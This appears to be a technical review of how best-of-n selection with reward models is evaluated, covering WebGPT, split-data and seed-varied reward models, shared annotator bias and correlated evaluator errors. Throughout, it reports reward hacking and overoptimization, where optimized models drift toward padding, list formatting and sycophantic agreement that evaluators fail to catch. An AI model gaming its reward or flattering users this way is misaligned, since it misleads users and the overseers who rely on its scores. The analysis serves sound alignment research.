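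A larger problem is that the labelers could make the same errors as both models. WebGPT's contractors judged whether an answer's claims were supported by a reliable source or were common knowledge, and did not have to research whether the answer was true. This made the task manageable, but Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that it rewards a model for choosing references that labelers will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence overall. If an answer cites one persuasive article and leaves out ten that contradict it, the selector and the evaluator may overrate it by similar amounts, and labelers following the same instructions may prefer it. Even if the evaluator's prediction then matched the human result exactly, the gain in accuracy would be smaller than it appears.

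One of the paper's tests gives a small example of a bias that selection didn't remove. The team drew 64 answers from the 175B model to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. The answer with the highest reward score said that weddings vary, but it was describing American weddings. The authors list the contractors' viewpoints among the possible causes, along with the pretraining data, the search results and their own team. Because the contractors may share the bias, their comparisons would be a poor way to check whether that answer deserved its score.

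OpenAI also had new contractors compare answers, giving them much shorter instructions and requiring them to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. They saw answers without citations and preferred those of the best-of-64 system to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. This is more independent evidence that the system was good, but it doesn't measure the gain from selection because the comparison was with Reddit answers rather than single answers from the same model. Asking these contractors to compare the best-of-64 answer with a random WebGPT answer would have tested the held-out gain with people who had not learned the original labeling rules.

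### Later uses of the estimator

Researchers still use the same weights, with many kinds of evaluator. After WebGPT, Gao and colleagues used the estimator with a reward model treated as the ground truth, as did *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024). *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), which covers reward models that judge answers about images, averages over subsets of 64 answers with GPT-4o as the evaluator. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose among 16 answers to questions about policies, contracts and regulations, and score the choice against reference labels. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) has no separate evaluator and calculates the winner's average rank under the selector's own scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) apply the weights to 8,192 answers per prompt in *Revisiting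 Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

The formula is the same in all these cases, but the meaning of the result depends on the evaluator. When a reward model is the ground truth in a simulation, its average score is the true gain by construction. When the evaluator is GPT-4o, the estimate measures how GPT-4o rates the winners, and WebGPT's agreement with human labelers is not evidence that those ratings are accurate.

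*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) repeated the comparison with people for image generation, and there the evaluator failed. The study tested whether the best of 16 images from a base model is as good as one image from a version trained by reinforcement learning. The selector, a vision-language model, rated how well each image matched its prompt. One evaluator was a vision-language model from another family, although it and the selector both used a Qwen3 language model internally. A second evaluator used an object detector, as did the reinforcement learning reward. People judged one selected image and one image from the trained model for each of 398 prompts.

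| Judge | Best-of-16 images judged correct | Trained model's images judged correct | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |
| Object detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |

The vision-language evaluator overstated the accuracy of the selected images by 6.7 points and that of the trained model's images by only 0.7. It accepted 95% of the correct images in both groups, but it also accepted 34.7% of the incorrect images the selector had chosen and 18.8% of those from the trained model. Bhatnagar attributes this to selection, because an incorrect image that one vision-language model ranks above 15 others is likely to have a mistake that another such model also misses. The two groups came from different generators, so some of the difference could have another cause. Two more vision-language evaluators,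 one from another model family and one four times as large, also tended to accept the incorrect images the selector had chosen.

The detector erred in the opposite direction. It accepted 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 images, so the gap it measured was about twice the one people found. This may be partly because it checked colors with the same classifier as the training reward, though its acceptance rates remained uneven when Bhatnagar replaced that classifier. Each evaluator was biased toward the method that had optimized against a similar evaluator.

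## Reward models trained on separate halves of one dataset

WebGPT trained its selector and its validation reward model on separate splits of one preference dataset. Three later experiments each split a dataset in two, trained a reward model on each part, and measured how the gap between the two models' scores changed with stronger optimization against one of them. One experiment optimized with reinforcement learning and the other two with best-of-n.

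### Reinforcement learning against one half

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used about 140,000 comparisons between pairs of responses in conversations. Crowdworkers had picked the more helpful response or, when they were trying to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The researchers split the comparisons in half and trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each half. They then used reinforcement learning to train language models of the same seven sizes to earn high scores from a reward model trained on the first half (the train model). Reward models trained on the second half (the test models) scored the same language models throughout training.

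In one series of runs, every language model learned from a 52B train model, while in the other, each learned from a train model of its own size. Each of the seven test models scored all seven language models, giving 49 evaluations per series. The researchers gave the scores a common zero by subtracting each reward model's average score on a held-out set of several thousand samples.

The train and test scores agreed closely at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the test model giving the lower score. Bai and colleagues concluded that reward models become less reliable at higher scores and that larger reward models are more robust. Language models trained against small reward models eventually got poor scores from the 52B test model, which supports the second conclusion. Larger test models also separated strong language models from weak ones more sharply, but this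 is weaker evidence because subtracting an average does not put different test models' scores on the same scale.

This experiment used a different method from best-of-n, one that could optimize much further. The KL divergence in its runs was typically below 100, while that of best-of-256 is only about 4.5. The experiment therefore shows that reward models trained on the two halves can come to disagree under strong optimization, but not at what n they would do so in best-of-n. Bai and colleagues tested best-of-n separately, with n up to 64, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the results at larger n. That test used human judges and did not involve the split.

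### Comparing predictions with crowdworkers' choices

A test model can reveal only part of the difference between a reward model's predictions and people's preferences. Bai and colleagues studied that difference in a separate run, with a reward model trained on all their data, including newer comparisons. The reward model's scores predicted a much larger improvement during training than crowdworkers' choices showed. To find out why, the researchers measured the improvement in four ways.

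| Judge | Material judged |
|---|---|
| Reward model's scores | Single responses to held-out prompts |
| Reward model's scores | Crowdworkers' conversations with the language models |
| Reward model's choices between pairs | The same conversations |
| Crowdworkers' choices between pairs | The same conversations |

The first two measures differ only in the conversations they use. With a held-out prompt, the language model adds one response to a conversation that other models wrote, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests, the two language models being compared wrote all the responses. This distribution shift explained a significant part of the shortfall. Replacing the reward model's scores with its choices made little difference. The rest of the shortfall is disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about the same conversations.

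The paper plots these measures but doesn't give percentages. It also doesn't estimate how much of the shortfall came from overfitting to one half of the data, since this run used a single reward model and no split. But the analysis suggests that when reward models trained on separate halves score responses to the same held-out prompts, the difference between their scores may not reveal that real conversations would go worse.

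### Best-of-n with two halves

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) applied the split to best-of-n to test whether a different design of reward model would depend less on its particular training examples. In their compositional design, a language model rates an answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and level of detail. A logistic regression then learns from human comparisons how much weight to give each rating and the answer's length, and the score is the weighted sum.

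The researchers took 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and SHP, which contains human-written replies to Reddit posts. For each dataset, they trained reward model A on 10,000 comparisons and reward model B on the other 10,000. A language model with 780 million parameters generated 256 answers to each of 100 new prompts. The researchers used A to pick the best of n answers, then compared A's and B's normalized scores for that answer.

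The gap between A and B was much larger for conventional reward models than for compositional ones, with n up to 256. The compositional version that used GPT-3.5 for the ratings was tested only up to n = 16. Swapping A and B did not change the result. The researchers also varied the training data from 100 to 10,000 comparisons. Compositional models agreed consistently from about 500 comparisons, while conventional ones agreed poorly, especially when data were scarce.

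Much of the compositional models' agreement resulted from their design. A and B used the same ratings from the same language model, so if it rated a false answer as factual, both received that error. Only the 14 weights could differ, and 10,000 comparisons are enough to estimate them precisely. By a rough calculation from the published weights, sampling noise makes up 1% or 2% of the variance of the scores, so A and B should have a correlation of about 0.98 or higher even if the ratings are poor. In an extreme case, if answer length were the only feature, A and B would give practically identical scores after normalization. The gap would be close to zero at every n, even though selection would just return the longest answer.

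Separate evidence is needed to show that the compositional models chose better answers. Go and colleagues asked Claude 2, a language model that had not supplied any ratings, to compare each best-of-16 winner with a random answer.

| Selector | Winner preferred, HH-RLHF | Winner preferred, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, ratings by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, ratings by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
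| Conventional, built on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both selectors use the same language model. On HH-RLHF the compositional selector was clearly better. On SHP it led by 1.6 points, with standard errors of about 4 points on each figure, so that gap alone could not establish an improvement. The compositional selector also did better on both datasets in a simulation that treated another reward model's scores as the true scores. The rank correlation between average proxy score and average true score as n increased was about 0.93 on both datasets for the compositional selector, compared with 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP for the conventional one. Together, these results suggest that the compositional design was an improvement.

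Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, repeated the A and B comparison on the same two datasets. They had a language model propose features, rather than choosing them by hand, and kept those that best helped another language model reconstruct the texts. GPT-4 then rated the answers on each feature. On HH-RLHF, A and B diverged only a little, and only at higher n. On SHP, a clear gap appeared at around n = 4 and persisted as n grew.

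Like Go and colleagues, they show the gaps in graphs without stating their sizes. They do report each reward model's accuracy, which is the share of human choices in a test set that the model predicts correctly. They also report its win rate, which is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's chosen answer to another answer picked at random.

| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
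|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 from Go and colleagues | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

On SHP, the model with five features had the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that SHP's comparisons are so variable that models with more features fit chance patterns. A model with only five features can fit fewer of these patterns, but it also lacks some information about what people prefer. Its win rate was the second highest, while the most accurate model had the lowest. The win rate is not fully independent evidence, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings and a version of it judged the winners. Still, the four models rank differently by gap, accuracy and win rate, so the gap is a poor substitute for the other two.

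### Both right, or both wrong in the same way

The shared-error model explains why the gap can mislead. When A selects, its gain is s·m(n) and the held-out gain from B is (Var V + Var C)·m(n)/s, where V is true quality and C the shared error. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap between A and B = Var U₁·m(n)/s.

Quality and shared error cancel, so the gap measures only A's private error. The table shows three invented pairs of reward models at n = 16. The variances in each pair sum to 1.

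| Var V | Var C | Var U₁ | A's gain | B's gain | Gap | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.77 | 1.68 | 0.09 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.77 | 1.68 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

The scores do not distinguish the first pair of models from the second, although both models are nearly right in the first row and wrong in the same way in the second. The third pair has a gap eight times as large, but selection with it works far better than with the second, and B measures the gain exactly. The gap also grows with n in every row because m(n) does, so a widening gap does not by itself mean that the answers are getting worse.

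If errors are unrelated to quality, a large gap still shows that A greatly overstates the true gain. The overstatement is (Var C + Var U₁)·m(n)/s, which is at least as large as the gap. A gap of 0.71 therefore means that A's scores are too high by at least 0.71. When the gap is 0.09, they are too high by at least 0.09, but the gap sets no upper limit on the error.

Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive because "train and test PMs may exhibit correlated robustness failures" (PMs are preference models, their name for reward models). But later in the same discussion, they say the test model doesn't share the train model's overconfidence because it learned from different data. This reasoning holds only for errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half of the dataset.

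In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found signs that training reward models on different comparisons does little to make their errors differ. They built groups of reward models from one pretrained language model and trained each member on its own random half of the comparisons. The labels came from another reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons, so the researchers knew the correct preference probabilities. Disagreement among the members was a weak guide to where the group was wrong, with a rank correlation between disagreement and error of at most 0.36.

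Gleave and Irving also trained groups in which every member used all the comparisons. Training each member on a random half instead made no significant difference to this correlation. They drew each half separately, so the halves overlapped, and two disjoint halves might do somewhat better. They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them came from the same pretrained model.

Eisenstein and colleagues later applied this explanation to the Anthropic experiment. They argued that the shared pretraining data limits the two models' diversity and "may understate the effect of reward hacking". Their experiments with different pretraining seeds support the criticism. If it is right, the true quality of Anthropic's language models could have stopped improving well before the two scores diverged at about 150,000 samples.

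The same doubt applies when a simulation uses a reward model as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to real settings because the scores of different reward models may be substantially correlated. Such a simulation also leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

### What a random split makes independent

| Source of error | In the two halves |
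|---|---|
| Slips and arbitrary choices in labeling single comparisons | Independent |
| Which prompts and answers happened to be included | Independent |
| Habits and blind spots of the annotators | Shared |
| Instructions to the annotators | Shared |
| Kinds of prompts, and the language models that wrote the answers | Shared |
| Pretraining text and, usually, the base model itself | Shared |
| Design of the reward model and its training method | Shared |

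The more comparisons support a false pattern in the data, the more likely it is to affect both halves. If three comparisons suggest that answers with a certain phrase are better, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all three fall in the same half. With ten comparisons, the chance is 1 in 512. The split is therefore much more likely to expose a flaw that rests on a handful of examples than one that runs through the dataset.

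A random split leaves annotators' habits in both halves of the data. Early in the Anthropic project, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data. If one of them labeled 5,000 comparisons, about 2,500 would land in each half, and both reward models would learn that person's preferences equally well. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, although they had been instructed to reward honesty. This preference would be nearly equally strong in both halves.

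Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Some of this disagreement must be random, and splitting the dataset makes that part independent between the two halves. The rest reflects consistent differences in judgment, and a model trained on either half would learn the crowdworkers' judgment.

The split also affected only the last stage of training. Anthropic first pretrained its reward models to predict text, then trained them on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on the crowdworkers' choices. This last stage was a single pass through the data with a learning rate one hundredth of that used in pretraining. The paper describes one language model of each size, so a train model and a test model of equal size apparently started from the same language model.

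One of Bai and colleagues' examples shows a kind of error that reward models trained on separate halves of a dataset would probably share. They gave their reward models two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In the first, the writer admitted not knowing. The second was fluent and detailed but contained mistakes, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models strongly preferred the second. They may have failed because the researchers wrote both answers, while the training data contained only answers written by language models. A model trained on either half of that data would also have seen no human-written answers.

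Halving the number of comparisons lowers a reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point at most, according to the formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data. If a developer trains the final selector on all the comparisons after the experiment, it will probably have less private error than A had, so the gap will overstate that error. The errors that A and B shared are likely to remain.

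## Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues trained all their reward models for a task on the same labels and varied only the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. Splitting a preference dataset, by contrast, gives two reward models different comparisons but usually the same base model. Varying the pretraining seed directly tests Gleave and Irving's earlier suspicion that a common pretrained model makes reward models too similar.

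### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The researchers used T5, a family of Google language models, in three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). At each size they pretrained five models from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text, each with a different seed. The seed determined a model's starting weights and the sample of C4 it saw, since no run covered the whole collection. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size per task.

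Two of the three tasks used human preferences. In TL;DR, a language model summarizes Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, it writes the next reply in a conversation, and the human comparisons come from Anthropic's dataset. In the third task, XSum/NLI, the reward models learned to judge whether a summary of a news article follows from the article. The best-of-n experiments covered TL;DR, with n up to 64, and Helpfulness, with n up to 32.

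The seed hardly affected accuracy on ordinary test data, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would treat the models as interchangeable. On average, the XL reward models predicted 71.4% of human choices on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25 models, and 69.2% on Helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

### One winner, three scores

Eisenstein and colleagues used each reward model in turn as the selector. They then averaged the selected answer's score from the selector itself, from reward models built on the same pretraining run, and from reward models built on other runs. Subtracting the score of a random answer gives these gains at n = 16.

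| Task | Size | Selector's gain | Held-out gain, same run | Held-out gain, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Base | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| TL;DR | Large | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| TL;DR | XL | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness | Base | 1.42 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| Helpfulness | Large | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Helpfulness | XL | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.23 |

Evaluators from the same pretraining run as the selector score the selected output almost as highly as the selector does. Their scores show a gain 9% to 24% larger than the scores of evaluators from other pretraining runs do. Repeating only the fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to get an independent evaluator.

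Larger models did not eliminate the difference between the two held-out gains. On TL;DR it was 0.15 at the base size, 0.30 at the large size and 0.23 at XL. On Helpfulness it shrank by about 40% from base to XL. Two tasks and three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The shared-error model converts these gains into shares of the variance of the selector's scores. For the XL models on TL;DR, evaluators from other pretraining runs measure 76% of the selector's gain. This share reflects true quality plus any error common to all the runs. Evaluators from the same run measure another 13%, which comes from errors specific to that run if errors are unrelated to quality. The remaining 11% is specific to the fine-tuning seed.

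These shares put a lower limit on the residual correlation between two models from the same run. If all of the 76% were quality, the correlation would be 13/(13 + 11), or about 0.55, and models from different runs would share no error. If a quarter of the 76% were shared error, the correlations would be 0.75 within a run and 0.44 between runs. Across the six combinations of task and size, the lower limit within a run ranges from 0.41 to 0.73. The experiment sets no upper limit, because the scores can't be used to separate quality from errors that all 25 reward models share.

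The shares barely changed with n. For the XL models on TL;DR, the gain according to other runs was 76% of the selector's gain at n = 2, 16 and 64. In the other five combinations, the share fell by less than four percentage points between the smallest and the largest n. The normal model predicts this, so a same-run evaluator would not have revealed the extra error up to n = 64.

Changing the pretraining seed often changes which answer a user would get. When choosing among 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same one only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on task and model size. Two from the same run agreed 55% to 70% of the time, while random picks would agree 6% of the time. Some of these disagreements are harmless, since two answers can be about equally good.

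### Two evaluators from outside the group

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that evaluators from the same pretraining run as the selector overestimate the true reward of the selected output. This is probably right, but the scores alone can't prove it, because reward models from one pretraining run might instead recognize a real merit that the others miss. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

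The study also used a reward model built on the larger, publicly available T5-XXL as an evaluator. It was trained on the same preference data as the others and was more accurate than the XL models, at 79.5% on TL;DR and 71.5% on Helpfulness. Another evaluator was PaLM-2, a separate Google language model that was not trained on the preference data. The researchers prompted it to choose the better of two answers, sampled eight verdicts for each order of the answers, and took the majority.

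They used these evaluators to compare single selectors with ensembles, which choose answers by combining several reward models' scores. The reward models in a fine-tune ensemble come from one pretraining run, and those in a pretrain ensemble come from different runs. The table covers XL reward models, with ensemble scores combined by simple averaging. It shows how often T5-XXL scored the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the same language model.

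| Selector | TL;DR, best-of-64 | Helpfulness, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Since averaging leaves shared errors in place, a fine-tune ensemble keeps the errors of its pretraining run, while a pretrain ensemble averages out part of them. Based on the shares calculated above, with five members and XL models on TL;DR, the variance of the combined score should fall to 0.91 of a single model's for a fine-tune ensemble and 0.81 for a pretrain ensemble. The gain seen by an outside evaluator should rise by 5% and 11% respectively, so the pretrain ensemble's improvement should be about 2.4 times the fine-tune ensemble's. In T5-XXL's average scores, it was 2.2 times. For Helpfulness, the predicted ratio is 1.8 and the actual ratio is 1.7. Across all six combinations, the predicted ratios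 range from 1.8 to 4.1 and the actual ratios from 1.7 to 4.8, with the combinations in nearly the same order.

This is good evidence that the normal model describes seed effects in best-of-n well. It doesn't show whether the run-specific part of the scores is error, since averaging would also help if each run had learned to reward a different real merit. It also doesn't measure errors common to every run, which T5-XXL may have learned from the same labels.

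PaLM-2 could not have learned these errors from T5-XXL's training data, and its best-of-n ratings mostly matched T5-XXL's. It rated the pretrain ensemble significantly higher than the fine-tune ensemble on TL;DR at n = 64. On Helpfulness at n = 32, the two ensembles did not differ significantly. Single reward models did worse than ensembles on both tasks. The ranking of the selectors therefore does not depend on T5-XXL's training data. Both evaluators could still overstate the size of the gains, and the study had no human ratings of the selected outputs to check them against.

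### What PaLM-2 revealed under reinforcement learning

The two evaluators disagreed more when the researchers used the reward models for reinforcement learning. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the language model close to its starting point during this training, and weakening the penalty lets the model optimize harder for reward. With base-size reward models on Helpfulness, T5-XXL's average scores were as follows.

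| Penalty weight | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Here overoptimization was visible even with an evaluator trained on the same preference data, and it appeared latest with the pretrain ensemble. With XL reward models, T5-XXL's scores kept rising in nearly every case as the penalty weakened. The researchers ran PaLM-2 only on the XL models because of its cost, and the win rates from its judgments fell as the KL divergence grew.

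Eisenstein and colleagues take this as a sign that an evaluator can overestimate performance when it was trained on the same preference data as the selector. The comparison supports this interpretation but does not isolate the data as the cause, because PaLM-2 also had a different architecture and pretraining, judged pairs instead of giving scores, and had biases of its own. The paper describes no such conflict between the evaluators for best-of-n, but selection from at most 64 answers may have been too weak to expose it.

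### Faults that new pretraining seeds did not remove

The researchers also read the outputs of language models trained by reinforcement learning and looked for striking changes. They then measured each change for a pretrain ensemble of large-size reward models and for each of its members.

| Task | Change during reinforcement learning | Same feature in the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answers in list format rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its members | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
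| TL;DR | With the ensemble, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post | Preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers, with the ensemble and all its members | No preference labels |

These faults probably have different origins. On TL;DR, the labels slightly favored length and copying, and optimization exaggerated that preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a similar effect in more recent reward models, where a modest skew in the training data can become a much stronger preference in the model. The lists are harder to explain, because annotators chose them no more often than they rejected them. The list format took over with only three of the ensemble's members, so a new pretraining seed sometimes did help, but the ensemble as a whole still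 adopted lists.

The missing numbers on XSum/NLI may not be a scoring error in the narrow sense. A summary without figures can't contradict the article's figures, so a reward model that measures only consistency with the article is right to score it highly. The high score becomes a fault when true quality means usefulness, and every reward model trained to measure consistency will share that fault, whatever its seed.

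Best-of-n can't amplify these features as much as reinforcement learning can, since it only picks from answers that the language model already writes. The effect can still be large. If 8% of answers are lists, 74% of sets of 16 contain at least one, so a strong enough shared bias toward lists could make 74% of the selected answers lists. An evaluator with the same bias would score this as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues measured the share of lists only under reinforcement learning. They do show one best-of-n reply from the Helpfulness task that was long-winded and didn't respond to the request, yet every reward model in a group scored it above average.

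*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgments of several evaluator models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' reward continued to rise, as had happened with a single evaluator. This experiment also used reinforcement learning, but the known answers make it possible to confirm that the evaluators were wrong together, which could only be inferred in the T5 study.

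### Why different seeds extrapolate alike

Changing the pretraining seed leaves the corpus, architecture, training objective and preference labels the same, so all the runs can learn the same regularities from the corpus and the labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues point to a known weakness of ensembles. Their members disagree about close calls near the training data, but can agree confidently on wrong scores for cases far from it. As an invented example, suppose that slightly longer summaries are slightly better in the labeled data, and that five reward models learn to add between 0.015 and 0.025 points per extra word. A summary ten words longer than usual gets a bonus of 0.15 to 0.25, and one sixty words longer gets 0.9 to 1.5. The training data contain no summaries that long, so none of the models has learned that the extra words are padding.

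The models disagree more about the very long summary than about the other one, but they all overrate it. Combining their scores cautiously does little to correct this. Taking the mean minus one standard deviation still gives the long summary a bonus of about 1, and taking the lowest of the five scores gives it 0.9. In the best-of-n experiments, the choice between the mean, the median and such cautious rules generally made little difference.

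### Later work on seeds and shared training

No published study seems to have repeated the full comparison on current reward models, even though Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models. Newer public families such as Pythia also include models that differ only in their seed. Recent studies do test parts of the explanation.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives evidence that the pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on an artificial task about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each model on a new task involving angles between cities, using examples from within one of two regions, and tested it on examples that combined the regions. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on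 the combined examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Accuracy on single-region examples did not reliably predict accuracy on the combined ones. When they fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen seeds each, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the boundary between success and failure.

This matches the T5 result, where reward models with equal accuracy disagreed about selected answers. The artificial task also shows why a second pretraining run may fail to expose a weakness. Of the 278 models, 216 fell into the group that did not generalize, so two models drawn at random would both belong to it about 60% of the time. (Two models can of course fail without making the same mistakes.)

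Another study measured how much disagreement models lose by sharing part of their training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models to a common point and then continued each in several copies that saw the remaining data in different orders. They compared the copies' disagreement with that of models trained separately from the start. If the copies share a fraction f of the training, the proportion of disagreement lost is roughly

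0.857 × f^0.445.

Copies that separate halfway through lose about 63% of the disagreement, and copies that separate with a tenth of the training left would lose about 82%. Two reward models on one base model separate even later, after all of the pretraining. Same-run pairs lose between 41% and 73% of the disagreement found between runs, by the calculation from the T5 gains. The figures are only roughly comparable because they use different measures of disagreement and because learning to score answers is a new task that may add its own variation. Both indicate that fine-tuning restores only part of the independence lost by sharing a base model.

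Fine-tuning methods that train fewer weights produce less disagreement between reward models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with continuing to train all the weights from the same point. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty from ten reward models that share everything except a final layer of 2,048 weights each. If the shared part represents a good and a bad answer identically, each model must give the two answers equal scores. An evaluator that shared all but the final layer with the selector could therefore correct only errors specific to the selector's final layer.

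More recently, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a base model still affects a reward model after preference training, though it compared base models from different developers, a larger change than a new seed. Reward models were trained on a Llama and a Gemma base with identical comparisons and settings, then used to rank one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based model gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based model to words about relationships. With about 77,000 comparisons, this difference narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

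*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports a stronger effect of the labels. It tested whether adding a short prefix to a text shifts a model's preferences. The base models had different patterns of bias before preference training, but after training on the same data, the patterns were similar across all the models. One possible explanation for the different results is that preference data strongly affect some habits and barely affect others. Models that started out different would then learn the same bias if it was consistent in the comparisons, but would keep their original leanings where the comparisons were uninformative.

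## Shared preference datasets and shared annotator biases

If annotators consistently favor a feature that doesn't make an answer better, every reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward it too. Using a new seed, another half of the dataset or a different base model changes how a reward model learns from those choices, but doesn't remove the annotators' bias from them.

### Label noise and annotator bias

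Annotators' mistakes affect reward models differently depending on whether they are random or systematic. If annotators accidentally mark the wrong answer in 10% of comparisons, whichever answer is better, an answer with a two-point lead wins 80% of its comparisons instead of 88%. A reward model then learns a lead of about 1.4 points, but the order of the answers stays the same. Random mistakes also add noise to the scores, and splitting the data randomly between two reward models makes that noise independent between them.

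Now suppose that annotators choose the more flattering of two equally good answers 56% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, flattery is worth 0.24 points. If each half of a dataset contains 100 such comparisons, a reward model's estimate of this bonus has a standard error of 0.20, so a model trained on one half might give flattery almost no bonus and a model trained on the other might give it 0.4. With 10,000 comparisons in each half, the standard error is 0.02, and both models give flattery about 0.24 points. The correct bonus is zero, so the extra data reduces the noise but leaves both models with the same error.

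*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats the state raters are in when they judge as a source of bias. The effect of one rater's bad afternoon is close to noise, but if long shifts make every rater favor answers that are easy to skim, that bias appears in both halves of the dataset.

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the remaining 5,500 for evaluation. Five contractors supplied about half of the project's data, so they strongly influenced both the selector and the validation reward model unless the data for the two were split by contractor. WebGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is consistent with each annotator independently reaching a common verdict 84% of the time. The common verdict could still be wrong, because a shared bias also makes annotators agree.

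### Best-of-n with a scorer that rewards agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-documented case. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in Anthropic's human preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from those features. It was 71.3% accurate on held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

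The researchers then selected answers with the reward model from Claude 2's training, which had learned partly from these comparisons and partly from judgments by AI models. For comparison, they made a less sycophantic scorer from the same reward model by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Each scorer chose among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3.

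The ordinary version consistently chose more sycophantic answers than the version with the request for truth. But compared with unselected answers, the answers it chose less often agreed with a user's mistaken belief about a factual question, and less often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. These were two of the three kinds of sycophancy that the researchers measured.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a possible explanation for this mixed result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that the direction of the change depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's belief and the learned reward among the original model's answers. Even if annotators prefer agreement when all else is equal, selection will still favor the other answers if the agreeing ones are worse in other ways that the reward model detects.

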